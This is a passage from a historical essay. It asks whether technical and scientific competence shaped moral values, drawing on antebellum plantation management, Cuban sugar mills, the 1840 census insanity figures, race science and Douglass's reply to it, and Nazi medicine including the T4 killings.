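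Eli Capell of Mississippi was the sort of diligent record-keeper Affleck wanted as a customer. On 10 October 1842, Capell's 15 pickers brought in 2,545 pounds of cotton, about 170 each, which he noted was the plantation's best day ever. He adopted Affleck's book in 1850 and eventually owned 80 people. Most planters were less diligent. Affleck claimed to sell 2,000 copies a year, at a time when more than 20,000 cotton planters owned over 30 slaves, and few buyers filled in every form. Olmstead and Rhode also argue in *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?* (2015) that comparing plantations with factories and modern management hides more than it reveals.

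A planter who kept Affleck's account books knew his slaves' names, ages, prices and daily output, and he often tracked that output more closely than northern manufacturers tracked their workers'. Many planters held false beliefs about race, and some scientists supplied them with more, but using the forms required no such belief. The forms recorded slaves' interests only where these affected the owner's profit.

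### Steam, vacuum and sugar

Sugar planters needed a factory as well as a field, because cane begins to lose its sugar once cut. Workers crushed the cane between rollers and boiled the juice until the sugar crystallised. In the older method, known as the Jamaica train, they ladled the juice along a row of open kettles over a fire, which used a lot of fuel and scorched some of the sugar.

By the start of the Civil War, steam engines drove about four-fifths of Louisiana's sugar mills. The richest planters also bought vacuum pans, which the English chemist Edward Howard had invented in 1813. A pump lowered the pressure inside the closed pan, so the syrup boiled at a lower temperature and scorched less.

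Norbert Rillieux, an engineer from New Orleans, greatly reduced the fuel needed for evaporation. In his apparatus, which he patented in 1843 and improved in 1846, the juice passed through a series of closed vessels. Steam heated the first vessel, and the vapour from its boiling juice heated the second, where lower pressure let the juice boil at a lower temperature. Vapour from the second vessel heated the third. A kilogram of steam can boil off about one kilogram of water in a single vessel, but nearly three kilograms when three vessels are linked this way. Manufacturers still use the principle to make sugar, condensed milk and other products.

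Rillieux was a free man of colour who had studied and taught in Paris. Some of the planters who bought his machine must have believed that Black people were incapable of inventing such a thing, and his success did not lead them to free anybody.

Cuba modernised on a larger scale. Its first railway, which ran inland from Havana towards the sugar district of Güines, opened in 1837, 11 years before mainland Spain had one. Enslaved men helped to build it. Lines from four ports opened up fertile new land in the 1840s and 1850s, and planters later laid track inside their estates to get the cane to the mill quickly (Bergad, *The Economic Viability of Sugar Production Based on Slave Labor in Cuba*, 1989). By the 1860s and 1870s, the most modern mills had vacuum pans and centrifuges, which spin the molasses away from the crystals. Engineers came from Britain and elsewhere to install and run the machinery.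 In 1868, Cuba produced 720,250 tonnes of sugar, more than 40% of the cane sugar on the world market (Scott, *Explaining Abolition*, 1984).

All this time, the planters were buying people from Africa. Spain had agreed by treaty to end the slave trade in 1820, but smugglers kept bringing captives to Cuba until 1867. Baptist notes that traders carried more than 2.7 million Africans to the Americas between 1808 and the American Civil War, most of them to Cuba and Brazil. Demand persisted partly because so many slaves died. In 1848, the British consul in Havana put the death rate among Cuban slaves at 5% a year. At that rate, without births or new arrivals, half of a workforce would die in less than 14 years.

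### Did machines undermine Cuban slavery?

The Cuban historian Manuel Moreno Fraginals argued in *El ingenio*, his study of the sugar mill, that slavery and advanced machinery were incompatible. Slaves had no stake in the work and no reason to look after expensive equipment, so a planter who wanted a modern mill had to hire wage workers. In his view, Cuban slavery was therefore already breaking down before the law abolished it. If he was right, the planters' growing technical competence destroyed slavery in Cuba without any of them having to change their values.

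Rebecca Scott compared the regions of the island and found the opposite of what this theory predicts. After the first emancipation law, in 1870, slavery persisted in the areas that produced the most sugar, where the mills were most advanced. Those mills also used many Chinese contract labourers, which defenders of Moreno's view can cite as support. But Scott doubts that these men count as wage workers, because their employers coerced them almost as harshly as slaves. She adds that if they did handle machinery better than slaves, it may have been because they could look forward to freedom or because their employers expected more of them.

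Some planters gave slaves bonuses and better treatment, which Moreno also read as signs that slavery was dissolving. Scott replies that such concessions could sometimes strengthen slavery.

Bergad's figures support the same conclusion. In the 1870s, a free worker on a Cuban sugar estate earned 25 pesos a month. Hiring a slave from another owner cost about the same, 17 pesos plus about 8 for upkeep, so planters apparently saw little difference in what the two could do. In four districts of Colón, in the heart of the sugar country, the number of mills rose from 73 in 1865 to 106 in 1876. Across Colón, annual income per worker rose from about 310 pesos to 362 in the same period. Bergad's records don't separate the output of slaves from that of Chinese or free workers, so they can't prove that slaves ran the machines well, but planters were clearly investing in new mills while keeping their slaves.

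### Invention, schools and industry

A plantation can become more productive while the society around it falls behind. In 1860, the slave states had about 39% of the American population but only about 16% of the capital in manufacturing. James McPherson's Civil War history, *Battle Cry of Freedom* (1988), includes a count of 143 important American inventions patented between 1790 and 1860. The free states produced 93% of them, although the slave states still had about 30% of the country's free people in 1860. That year, the town of Lowell, Massachusetts, had more cotton spindles than all 11 future Confederate states combined.

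McPherson reports that in the mid-nineteenth century about 80% of white southerners could read and write, against more than 95% of adults in New England. A third of white southern children were enrolled in school, for an average of three months a year, compared with three-quarters of children in New England, for six months. Only about a tenth of slaves could read, and several states made it a crime to teach them. Slaves were nearly a third of the region's people, so the slave states were deliberately denying an education to millions who might have become engineers, teachers or inventors.

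Patent counts understate what southerners invented because nobody could patent a cotton seed. Olmstead and Rhode judge that southern cotton breeders achieved far more than northern wheat breeders. White incomes were high too, and Baptist points out that five of the six states with the highest averages in 1860 were in the cotton belt. Those averages leave out the enslaved people who picked the cotton. High income from one crop also gave planters little reason to build factories.

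The gap may have causes besides slavery, such as climate and each region's crops. Olmstead and Rhode (2020) cite the economists Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff, who argued that early factories relied on cheap female and child labour, but Southern women and children were already valuable in the cotton fields because they picked nearly as well as men. In the North, most farmers worked their own land and paid for public schools. Free farmers growing cotton might also have been slow to build factories, but they would have had no reason to forbid a third of the population to read.

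Olmstead says economic historians generally agree that slavery harmed economic development. This gives the optimist some support, because it suggests that bad values make a society somewhat less competent. But the harm fell mainly on slaves and poorer whites, who had little say over whether slavery continued, while the more influential planters were growing richer.

### How slavery ended

In 1860, slave prices were high and buyers clearly expected slavery to last. Abraham Lincoln won that year's presidential election on a promise to stop slavery spreading to new territories, and 11 slave states left the Union rather than accept this. In the war that followed, hundreds of thousands of slaves escaped to the Union armies, and nearly 200,000 Black men fought for the North. The Thirteenth Amendment freed the remaining slaves in December 1865. The North's factories and railways helped it win, so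 the South's industrial weakness contributed to the end of slavery, but only because there was a war. Many northerners had come to think slavery was wrong, and without them there would have been no Republican Party to elect Lincoln. The planters had access to the same arguments but had far more money at stake, and few accepted abolition until they had lost the war.

Emancipation in Cuba took nearly 20 years. Rebels in the east rose against Spain in 1868 and offered freedom to slaves who joined them. Spain responded in 1870 with the Moret Law, which freed slaves over 60 and children born since the rising began. The peace of 1878 freed slaves who had fought on either side. Slaves in the east who had stayed at work saw that the rebels had gained more, and in 1879 many refused to keep working. Spain abolished slavery in name in 1880 but left the former slaves bound to their masters, and it released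 the last of them in 1886.

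## Race science and the defence of American slavery

In the decades before the Civil War, American slaveholders increasingly used science to defend slavery. Doctors and naturalists claimed that Black people had smaller brains or belonged to a separate species, and that freedom drove them mad. A person who sincerely believed that freedom caused madness could have opposed emancipation out of kindness, but planters who had already decided to keep their slaves also had good reason to welcome such claims. The way slavery's defenders responded when others corrected their facts is some evidence of whether the false beliefs or the wish to keep slaves came first.

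### Insanity in the 1840 census

The 1840 census was the first in the United States to count people with mental illnesses and disabilities, whom it grouped as "insane and idiots". By its totals, one Black person in 144 in the free states was in this group, compared with one in 1,558 in the slave states. The rates for white people were nearly the same, at about one in 995 in the free states and one in 945 in the slave states. In Maine, the recorded rate for Black residents was one in 14.

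In June 1843 a Richmond magazine, the *Southern Literary Messenger*, published a long defence of slavery based on these figures. The Library of Virginia (2020) quotes the magazine's prediction that general emancipation would "eventually prove fatal to the emancipated race".

Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts doctor who studied insanity, at first believed the totals too. In September 1842 he suggested that slavery spared people the strain of directing their own lives. Then he looked at the figures for individual towns. Worcester was listed as having 133 insane Black people living at public expense, but Jarvis knew these were the white patients of the state hospital there. Correcting this one entry lowered the recorded rate of insanity among Black people in Massachusetts from one in 43 to one in 129.

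Jarvis went on to compare the number of Black residents with the number of insane Black residents in every town, city and county. Jarvis's *Insanity among the Coloured Population of the Free States* (1844) lists dozens of places where the two could not both be right, including these:

| Town | Black residents | Insane Black residents |
|---|---|---|
| Scarborough, Maine | 0 | 6 |
| Limerick, Maine | 0 | 4 |
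| Dresden, Maine | 3 | 6 |
| Ellington, New York | 0 | 5 |
| Stafford, New Jersey | 1 | 7 |
| Worcester, Massachusetts | 151 | 133 |

Worcester's 151 Black residents included 36 children under ten. Even if every older Black resident had been insane, the figure of 133 would have had to include 18 of these children.

In December 1844, Jarvis and two colleagues from the American Statistical Association sent Congress a longer list of errors in the census. In 32 Maine towns, the census had recorded eight Black residents in total but 69 insane Black people, nearly three-quarters of the state's total. The Worcester census taker had listed 133 insane Black paupers in the household of the hospital's superintendent on one page and no Black people in that household on another. The Massachusetts Medical Society had also checked with almost every household in the state that was recorded as having an insane,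 blind or deaf Black person. Nearly all replied that they had no such person, and most said they had a white person with one of these conditions whom the census had missed.

Most of these errors were probably unintentional. Harriet Beecher Stowe, who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, accused officials of deliberate falsification, but Jarvis and his colleagues found equally absurd figures on subjects that had nothing to do with race. For example, the census listed four colleges in Maine, which had two, and recorded no farmers in some farming counties.

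### Calhoun keeps the figures

John C. Calhoun of South Carolina became Secretary of State in the spring of 1844, which put him in charge of the department responsible for the census. On 18 April, three months after Jarvis's article appeared, he wrote a letter to Richard Pakenham (1844), the British minister in Washington, explaining why the United States meant to annex Texas, where Britain hoped to see slavery abolished. Calhoun replied that, according to the census, Black people in the states that had freed them had sunk into poverty and vice, with deafness, blindness and insanity "to a degree without example".

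Calhoun may not have read Jarvis by then. But when members of Congress raised the errors, he answered that nobody had found any "gross or material" ones. When they persisted, he assigned the investigation to William Weaver, who had run the census and whose household included eight slaves.

In his report of early 1845, Weaver admitted the mistake about Worcester and found that Jarvis had misread the figures for 11 of 79 disputed places. He explained most of the others by supposing that the insane people were homeless wanderers. This explanation is weak, because officials who counted a wanderer as insane in a town should also have counted that person in its population.

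Weaver's main defence was that errors were equally likely in both directions and would balance out. They would not have, because the free states had far more white cases than Black ones to misrecord. If insanity had been as common among the 171,894 Black people in those states as in the country as a whole, about one in 979, there would have been roughly 176 Black cases. The census recorded 1,191. The same states had 9,603 white cases. If officials had put even a tenth of these in the wrong column, they would have added about a thousand to the Black total, nearly the whole excess. The same rate of error among the 176 Black cases would have moved fewer than 20 people into a white total of almost 10,000.

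Southern newspapers eagerly reprinted Weaver's report, and the *Charleston Mercury* declared that it had "utterly demolished" the critics. Congress was less convinced, and consulted Jarvis and other statisticians about the 1850 census, which was the first to record the name of every free person. Lemuel Shattuck, one of the statisticians, wanted to record the names of slaves as well, but southern legislators prevented it.

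Calhoun had already made up his mind about slavery in 1837, three years before the census, when he told the Senate in a speech known as *Slavery a Positive Good* that the South "will not, cannot, surrender our institutions". His letter to Pakenham contains a second argument, which does not depend on the census figures. He takes it as a maxim that two such different races cannot live together in nearly equal numbers unless one rules the other. Jarvis and Calhoun both accepted the false totals at first, but only Jarvis, who owned no slaves, changed his mind.

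### Skulls, species and a disease of running away

Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia doctor, collected hundreds of human skulls from around the world. To measure a skull's capacity, he plugged its openings, filled it with white pepper seed, then poured the seed into a measuring cylinder. His *Crania Americana* (1839) gave an average of 87 cubic inches for 52 "Caucasian" skulls and 78 for 29 "Ethiopian" ones. He later switched to lead shot because the seeds packed unevenly.

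In 1978 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that Morton had unconsciously skewed his results. In 2011 the anthropologist Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured nearly half of the skulls and found that Morton had mostly measured them accurately. The larger problem was what he and his admirers inferred from the results. Morton did not adjust for sex or height, although men and tall people tend to have larger skulls. The groups also overlapped a great deal. His largest Ethiopian skull held 94 cubic inches, well above the Caucasian average. A few years before Morton, the anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had measured skulls in Heidelberg by filling them with millet seed. He stressed the overlap, concluded that Black and white people had equal abilities, and used this result to argue against slavery.

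Morton came to believe in polygenism, the theory that human races had separate origins and were separate species. Naturalists usually took fertile offspring as a sign that the parents belonged to one species, and people with one Black and one white parent had children of their own. Morton answered this objection in his *Letter to the Rev. John Bachman, D.D., on the question of hybridity* (1850) and related papers by collecting reports of different animal species that had produced fertile hybrids.

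Josiah Nott, a surgeon and slaveholder in Mobile, Alabama, took polygenism much further. In 1854 he and the Egyptologist George Gliddon published *Types of Mankind*, a book of more than 700 pages which argued that Black people were permanently inferior. One set of drawings compares the head of a Greek statue of Apollo, a Black man with exaggerated features and a chimpanzee. The two men wanted politicians to use this kind of work, and Gliddon had sent Morton's books to Calhoun in 1844.

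Nott helped to write the best-known scientific defence of slavery, but he was also an able doctor who did serious medical research. In 1848, when many physicians blamed yellow fever on bad air, he argued that living organisms, probably insects or something smaller, spread it. He did not single out the mosquito, which American army doctors confirmed as the carrier only in 1900, but he was closer to the truth than most of his profession. Yellow fever killed four of his children in 1853.

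A state medical association asked Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, to report on the diseases of Black people. In 1851 he claimed that a mental illness made slaves run away. He called it drapetomania, from the Greek words for a runaway slave and madness. He said masters caused it by treating slaves as equals or by treating them cruelly. He recommended looking after slaves like children and whipping those who became sulky without cause.

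Cartwright assumed that slaves were better off with their masters, so he concluded that anyone who fled must be ill. Escapes could not count against this theory, because he treated every runaway as another case of the disease. The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted pointed out that white indentured servants had often run away too, and suggested that Africans must have caught the disease from Europeans. In a letter enclosing his article, Cartwright wrote that he hoped the findings might help to save the Union if someone brought them into politics.

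### Defenders of slavery who rejected the science

Around 1850, Nott noted with satisfaction that naturalists everywhere were adopting his view of race, but said the clergy were not. Many southern clergymen rejected polygenism, the theory that races are separate species, because the Bible traces everyone back to Adam. If slavery's defenders had depended on this theory, we would expect these clergymen to have drifted towards abolition.

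John Bachman, Morton's opponent in the dispute over hybrids, was a Lutheran pastor in Charleston and a naturalist who worked with John James Audubon on a book about American mammals. In 1850 he published a book arguing on scientific grounds that all humans are one species. Yet, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *John Bachman*, he condoned slavery, championed his state's secession and worked hard for the Confederacy. Thomas Smyth, another Charleston pastor who defended slavery, published his own book on human unity the same year. Moore's *Unity of the Human Race* reviewed both books.

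*The offspring of infidelity* recounts that the Presbyterian theologian James Henley Thornwell denounced polygenism as part of an effort to prove Christianity false. In a sermon in Charleston in 1850, he said that southern Christians were not ashamed to call the slave their brother. He defended slavery in the same sermon by arguing that the master owned a right to the slave's labour but not the slave himself, even though masters could still sell slaves away from their families.

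This comparison is weaker than it could be because the clergymen still held some false beliefs about Black people. Bachman thought Africans were an inferior variety of the single human species and incapable of governing themselves. His example therefore shows that rejecting the theory of separate species did not make people give up slavery, but we cannot know from it what he would have done if someone had also convinced him that Black people were as intelligent as he was.

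Abraham Lincoln distinguished between Black people's abilities and their rights. In an 1858 debate he said that a Black man was perhaps not his equal "in moral or intellectual endowment", but was his equal in the right to eat the bread that his own hands had earned. Many northerners who opposed slavery believed far worse things about Black people. Thomas Jefferson had made the same distinction in an 1809 letter, though he continued to keep slaves. He wrote that whatever Black people's degree of talent, "it is no measure of their rights", and pointed out that Isaac Newton's superior mind had not made him anyone's master.

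Believing that Black people were inferior therefore did not commit anyone to supporting slavery, and Jefferson's case suggests that even a slaveholder who saw this might do very little about it. The laws against teaching slaves to read also make it hard to believe that doubts about Black intelligence were the main obstacle to ending slavery, since lawmakers would have had no reason to pass them if they thought slaves could not learn.

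### Douglass's answer

On 12 July 1854, Frederick Douglass gave a commencement address at Western Reserve College in Ohio. He had escaped from slavery in Maryland and become the best-known Black abolitionist in the country. The faculty, trustees and president had tried to get the students to withdraw their invitation, but nearly three thousand people came to hear him. The address, *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered* (1854), is partly a reply to books like *Types of Mankind*, which had appeared that April and sold out immediately.

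Douglass spent most of the address on their evidence. Morton had described the ancient Egyptians as brown, with rather thick lips and black, curly hair, but insisted they were unrelated to Black Africans. Douglass remarked that a man who looked like that would easily pass for Black in America. He complained that illustrators set the finest European heads beside the most degraded African ones, and never drew educated Black men such as the minister Henry Highland Garnet. One naturalist had written that Africans never devised an alphabet or a grammatical language. Douglass answered that a West African had recently invented an alphabet, and he held up a printed grammar of Mpongwe, a language of the Gabon coast. He also thought that hardship shaped people's bodies. Poor Irish people at a meeting in Dublin had strongly reminded him of plantation slaves.

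Some of his own science was wrong. He stated as fact that children inherit their intellect from their mothers, and he seems to have exaggerated how quickly climate alters skin colour. But near the end he argued that even "if all this reasoning be unsound", it would still be neither just nor wise to enslave anyone. He said that any reason supporting human rights for one variety of people supports them for all, because all people "have the same wants, arising out of a common nature".

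This argument does depend on one fact, that Black people have the same wants as everyone else, but slaveholders relied on that fact every day. An overseer could threaten a man with the whip, or with the sale of his children, only because the man feared pain and loved his family. Later discoveries about skulls or the origin of species could not have weakened Douglass's argument, and a defender of slavery who lost the scientific debate would still have had to answer it.

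The *Richmond Examiner*, which Douglass quotes, had admitted that if a Black man had the same right to liberty as a white man, slaveholders were committing "the greatest wrong and robbery". It avoided this conclusion by denying that he was a man. Bachman and Thornwell accepted that he was a man but found other reasons to deny him that right to liberty.

### Which came first

Douglass thought self-interest gave rise to the racial theories used to defend slavery. Pride and selfishness in clever people, he said, "never want for a theory to justify them". He estimated that 99 in every 100 American supporters of polygenism also believed that white people were entitled to enslave Black people.

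That explains the South better than it explains the scientists. Morton lived in Philadelphia and had no plantation to protect. Neither did Louis Agassiz, a Harvard naturalist who also became a polygenist. *The offspring of infidelity* traces the theory to several sources, including the quarrel between science and religion. Prejudice was also common in the North. Self-interest had more influence on which theories slaveholders adopted and how they treated objections. Nott told them that Black people were a separate species, while Thornwell told them that the slave was their brother. Southerners used both of these contradictory claims to defend slavery, which suggests that the defence didn't depend on either.

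The false beliefs still did some harm. They probably made slavery easier to accept for white people who owned no slaves, and for politicians elsewhere who wanted to avoid the subject. Better information might have turned some of these people against slavery. But Virginians had kept African slaves for nearly two centuries before Morton measured his first skull, so race science cannot have led them to start.

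The case supports the possibility claim fairly well. Nott and Bachman were skilled investigators, and neither supported slavery merely because he had misread data.

The episode also gives the tendency claim some support. As American science advanced, some able people used it to invent new excuses for slavery, and the planters with the most at stake were generally the last to accept a correction. But Jarvis trained in the same scientific culture, and Douglass drew on its scholars for his speech. The episode shows that learning did little to change the minds of people whose income depended on slavery, but not whether it made Americans in general more or less likely to support slavery.

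This case also complicates the argument that reality corrects people's beliefs but not their goals. Events corrected the beliefs that slaveholders had to act on, but slaveholders were free to choose the beliefs they needed only to justify themselves. Planters needed accurate weights for their cotton because a wrong figure would cost them money at the next sale. Nott had to be right about yellow fever to protect his patients and his own children. But Calhoun lost nothing by being wrong about insanity in Maine, and the mistake helped him argue for annexing Texas.

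## Nazi Germany: physicians and rocket engineers

On 28 February 1931, nearly two years before Adolf Hitler came to power, Germany's interior minister issued rules for doctors who wanted to try new treatments or experiment on people. The *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* (1931) distinguished a new therapy, which a doctor uses to help a particular patient, from an experiment that serves only research. Doctors needed informed consent for both, though they could try a new therapy without it in an emergency. They had to test on animals first, and they could not experiment on dying people or run any experiment that might endanger a child.

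These rules were unusually advanced. Prussia, the largest German state, had issued narrower ones in 1900, which *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) describes as the first state regulations on human research anywhere. The editor of the medical journal *The Lancet* had brought together the commission's 20 historians, doctors and ethicists.

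The Nazi government left the 1931 rules in force but had no system for enforcing them. The head of the Reich Health Office still cited them when he assessed two trials on German subjects, and a textbook on medical research explained informed consent. In the concentration camps, doctors ignored the rules. At Ravensbrück, Karl Gebhardt, a professor of surgery, created infected wounds in 74 healthy young Polish resistance fighters to test drugs for wounded soldiers. At Dachau, doctors put prisoners in low-pressure chambers to learn what happens to a pilot who bails out at high altitude. About 70 to 80 of these prisoners died, according to the historian Robert Proctor in *Nazi Medical Ethics*.

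Historians have documented more than 300 such experiments on over 27,000 people. Some followed a recognisable scientific method. Gebhardt, for example, made the wounds as alike as possible so he could compare treatments. The rules of the experimenters' own government required consent, so they can't plead that nobody had thought of it.

### Smoking and lung cancer

German doctors were also among the first to show that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1939 Franz Müller, who worked at a hospital in Cologne, compared 86 men with lung cancer to 86 healthy men of similar ages. Doll and Hill report his figures in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), a British study that later helped to convince the world. The patients included 56 heavy smokers and three non-smokers, while the healthy men included 31 heavy smokers and 14 non-smokers. The ratio of heavy smokers to non-smokers was about eight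 times as high among the patients, which suggests that heavy smoking raised the odds of lung cancer roughly eightfold.

Four years later, two pathologists in Jena, Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger, sent questionnaires about smoking to the families of people who had died of cancer and to living men in their fifties. The Financial Times' *Science in the shadow of the Third Reich* reports that they argued against a rival theory, that car exhaust was to blame, by pointing out that lung cancer was rising as fast in the countryside as in the cities and was far more common in men than in women, although both breathed nearly the same amount of fumes. The pathologists found a strong link between heavy smoking and lung cancer but none between smoking and stomach cancer. If grieving families had exaggerated how much their relatives smoked, a link should have appeared for stomach cancer too.

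In *The Nazi War on Cancer*, Proctor (1999) slightly overstates the evidence when he credits German researchers with proving that smoking was the main cause of lung cancer. Schairer and Schöniger thought their own conclusion "only likely", and Richard Doll later called their study important but short of decisive proof.

Proctor also describes a wide range of Nazi public health campaigns. Officials restricted the use of asbestos, banned a food dye they suspected of causing cancer, and required bakeries to make whole-grain bread. Hitler and his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, discussed recent advances in cancer research in the early hours of 22 June 1941, while waiting for the invasion of the Soviet Union to begin. The health measures were for Germans whom the regime valued. Employers screened German workers for lung disease and later used slave labourers for the dirtiest jobs.

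In *Tobacco policies in Nazi Germany*, Bachinger, McKee and Gilmore searched the regime's laws, newspapers and internal papers and found that its campaign against smoking followed no consistent policy. Officials seldom enforced the ban on smoking in trains, the army gave soldiers free cigarettes, and Goebbels blocked a national media campaign in 1941. German research on smoking and cancer went back to the 1920s, and one of its pioneers, Fritz Lickint, was a social democrat whom the Nazis denied promotion. The discoveries are therefore good evidence of how capable German medicine was, but most of the credit belongs to a tradition the Nazis inherited.

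Karl Astel, who paid for Schairer and Schöniger's study, connects this research closely with murder. He ran an institute in Jena that researched the dangers of tobacco, with 100,000 Reichsmarks from Hitler's office. *The Campaign Against Tobacco*, a chapter of Proctor's book, notes that he snatched cigarettes from the mouths of smokers on campus. He was also a fierce antisemite who called for the killing of disabled people, and the Financial Times reports that he helped organise it. Schairer was one of about ten million people who joined the Nazi party, but his study of smoking harmed nobody. Astel is better evidence about competence and values than Schairer, because he worked to protect Germans from lung cancer while helping to organise the killing of disabled people.

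### How many doctors joined the party

Doctors joined the Nazi party earlier and in larger numbers than members of other professions. Proctor counts more than 38,000 doctors in the party by 1942, about half of the profession. Czech and colleagues put the share at 50% to 65% by 1945. Before Hitler took office, nearly 3,000 doctors, about 6% of the total, already belonged to the National Socialist Physicians' League.

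We cannot tell from party membership alone why a doctor joined. Many were attracted by the party's interest in race and heredity, but doctors also had material reasons to join. Their incomes had fallen in the 1920s, and more than a tenth of their colleagues were Jewish. When the government drove these colleagues out, other doctors took over their jobs and patients. In 1926 the average lawyer earned 6,000 Reichsmarks a year more than the average doctor, but by 1936 doctors were earning 2,000 more than lawyers.

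What doctors did is better evidence of their values than whether they joined the Nazi party. In July 1933 the government passed a law that allowed it to sterilise people by force for conditions it considered hereditary, including epilepsy, schizophrenia and "congenital feeblemindedness". Psychiatrists helped to draft the law, which drew partly on an American model, and doctors sat as judges on the courts that applied it. *Not a slippery slope or sudden subversion*, a study of German medical journals from 1933, concludes that the profession was so eager to sterilise people that the new government had to hold it back. By 1945 doctors had sterilised at least 310,000 people, and about 5,000 had died as a result, nearly all of them women.

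Doctors could avoid taking part. The law required them to report patients with these conditions, but many in private practice didn't, and historians know of no case in which the authorities punished a doctor for not reporting.

### The T4 programme

Hitler authorised the killing of psychiatric patients in a secret letter to his doctor Karl Brandt and the official Philipp Bouhler. He signed it in October 1939 but dated it 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland. The letter described the killing as a "mercy death" for the incurably ill. No law permitted the killings, and none of the victims had asked to die.

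The office that ran the programme was at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, which is why historians call it T4. Czech and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. The director of each psychiatric institution filled in a questionnaire about every patient. The most important question was usually whether the patient could work.
2. About 40 doctors in all assessed the forms and decided who should die.
3. The medical director of T4 made the final decision. This was Werner Heyde, a professor of psychiatry at Würzburg, and later Paul Nitsche, who ran an asylum.
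4. Staff moved the chosen patients to one of six killing centres, five of them former psychiatric institutions. Doctors there released carbon monoxide into a gas chamber, and workers burned the bodies.

Each centre had more than 50 employees, including nurses, clerks and drivers. By its own count, the programme murdered 70,273 people this way between January 1940 and August 1941. In 1941 the staff at Hadamar, one of the centres, held a party to mark the cremation of their 10,000th victim, and everyone received a bottle of beer.

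T4 was only one of several programmes for killing patients. Another began with a government order of August 1939 that doctors and midwives report disabled children under a certain age. Two paediatricians and a psychiatrist chose which of them should die, and staff on about 30 special wards killed them, mostly with overdoses of sedatives. These often caused pneumonia, which doctors could then enter as the cause of death. Czech and colleagues give the following estimates for the programmes, though the records for the occupied Soviet Union are very incomplete:

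| Programme | Years | Main methods | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in Poland and the Soviet Union | 1939–45 | Shooting, gas, explosives | 40,000 |
| Disabled children | 1939–45 | Overdoses, starvation, neglect | 7,000–10,000 |
| T4 gassings | 1940–41 | Carbon monoxide | about 70,000 |
| Killings inside ordinary institutions | 1939–45, mostly after 1941 | Starvation, overdoses, neglect | up to 120,000 |
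| Sick concentration camp prisoners | 1941–43 | Gas, at T4 centres | about 10,000 |

Hitler suspended the T4 gassings on 24 August 1941, three weeks after the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen denounced them in a sermon. Czech and colleagues think the bishop and other protesters influenced this decision. Proctor points out that the planners had meant from the start to kill one in every thousand Germans, or 70,000 people, and had just reached that number. Both explanations may be right. The doctors kept killing patients in ordinary hospitals, where it was harder to see, and these later deaths probably outnumber those in the T4 gas chambers.

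More than 90 T4 employees later helped run the extermination camps of Bełżec, Sobibor and Treblinka, where the SS, the Nazi party's armed elite, murdered about 1.7 million Jews. Irmfried Eberl, a doctor who had directed two T4 centres, became the first commandant of Treblinka. About 280,000 people died there in the few weeks before his superiors dismissed him for failing to run the camp as they expected.

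### The nation as the patient

These doctors had not simply abandoned medical ethics. In 1939 German medical schools introduced a compulsory course on law and professional duties, making Germany one of the first countries to teach ethics to every medical student. Rudolf Ramm wrote in the course textbook that "only a good person can be a good physician".

The course taught that a doctor's first duty was to the *Volk*, the German people imagined as one racial body that lives on across generations. If the nation is the patient, each person is like one of its organs. A doctor looks after a healthy organ for the body's sake and may cut out a harmful one. Nazi ideology excluded Jews from this body, and Nazi propaganda portrayed them as an infection.

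The doctors also argued on economic grounds that a patient who would never work again took up a bed, food and a nurse's time that in wartime could go to a wounded soldier. The lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche had made a similar case in 1920, when they called for the killing of people whose lives they considered "unworthy of living". Many leading psychiatrists had a professional motive too, since they wanted to improve the standing of psychiatry by concentrating on patients they could cure.

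Parts of this reasoning depended on factual errors. Officials treated poverty, drinking and petty crime as signs of bad heredity. In Vienna they collected files on 767,000 people to judge their biological value, but genuine hereditary diseases played only a small part in these judgements. Better knowledge of genetics would have removed the stated reason for many sterilisations.

It would have saved far fewer of the patients in T4. The assessors selected patients mainly by their ability to work and need for care, and heredity mattered much less. They were probably right about many of the facts, since someone with a severe chronic illness often did need a bed for life. They were wrong to conclude that they could therefore kill that person. Proctor finds the same reasoning in the camp experiments. A doctor who gave no weight to the lives of Russian prisoners could understand drugs and the human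 body correctly and still regard the deaths of 100 prisoners as justified by a better chance of saving one German pilot.

Even the economic argument was partly an excuse. From the summer of 1940, T4 killed Jewish patients regardless of their illness, chances of recovery or ability to work. Doctors who cared only about saving beds and money would have spared the Jewish patients who could work. The programme's managers also lied to families about how their relatives had died, so they evidently knew that many Germans would not accept the argument.

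Many doctors had the same knowledge and behaved differently. No psychiatrist had to take part in the killings, and some refused without suffering for it. In the Warsaw ghetto, Jewish doctors who were themselves starving ran hospitals, secretly taught about 500 medical students and studied the effects of hunger on their patients. They hoped their measurements would one day be evidence of the crime. Anna Braude-Heller, who directed a children's hospital there, turned down chances to escape so that she could look after her patients, and died with them in 1943.

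The SS also forced prisoners with medical training to work for it. One of them at Buchenwald was Ludwik Fleck, a Jewish microbiologist from Lviv and an important philosopher of science. He and other prisoners made a working typhus vaccine, which they secretly gave to fellow prisoners while supplying the SS with a useless version.

Such comparisons are the best reason to think that medical knowledge did not determine what a doctor valued. But as with the imaginary surgeons who poisoned their patients, we can't infer from individual cases whether medical training made people more or less humane on average. Doctors joined the Nazi Party at a higher rate than lawyers or teachers, but they also had more to gain from joining.

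Czech and colleagues blame the crimes of Nazi medicine on corrupt moral choices and on dangers that they think are inherent in modern scientific medicine. They reject the comforting ideas that Nazi medicine was mostly pseudoscience and that only a few fanatics committed its crimes. Proctor doubts that anything in science itself was responsible and puts more weight on the state's role. Events in Prussia and then under the Nazis support him. In 1932 a committee of Prussian medical experts drafted a sterilisation law that required consent. A year later, under a government that shared their aims and had no interest in consent, the experts had the power to use force.

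The killing of patients continued until foreign armies occupied Germany, and in one place slightly longer. Staff at the Kaufbeuren asylum in Bavaria killed a four-year-old boy named Richard Jenne on 29 May 1945, three weeks after Germany surrendered and a month after American troops arrived in the town.

### What was new in the V-2

The engineers who built the V-2 rocket also combined advanced work with atrocity. The V-2 was the first long-range guided ballistic missile. A German army team, whose technical director was Wernher von Braun, developed it at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. It was about 14 metres tall and could carry a one-tonne warhead about 300 kilometres.

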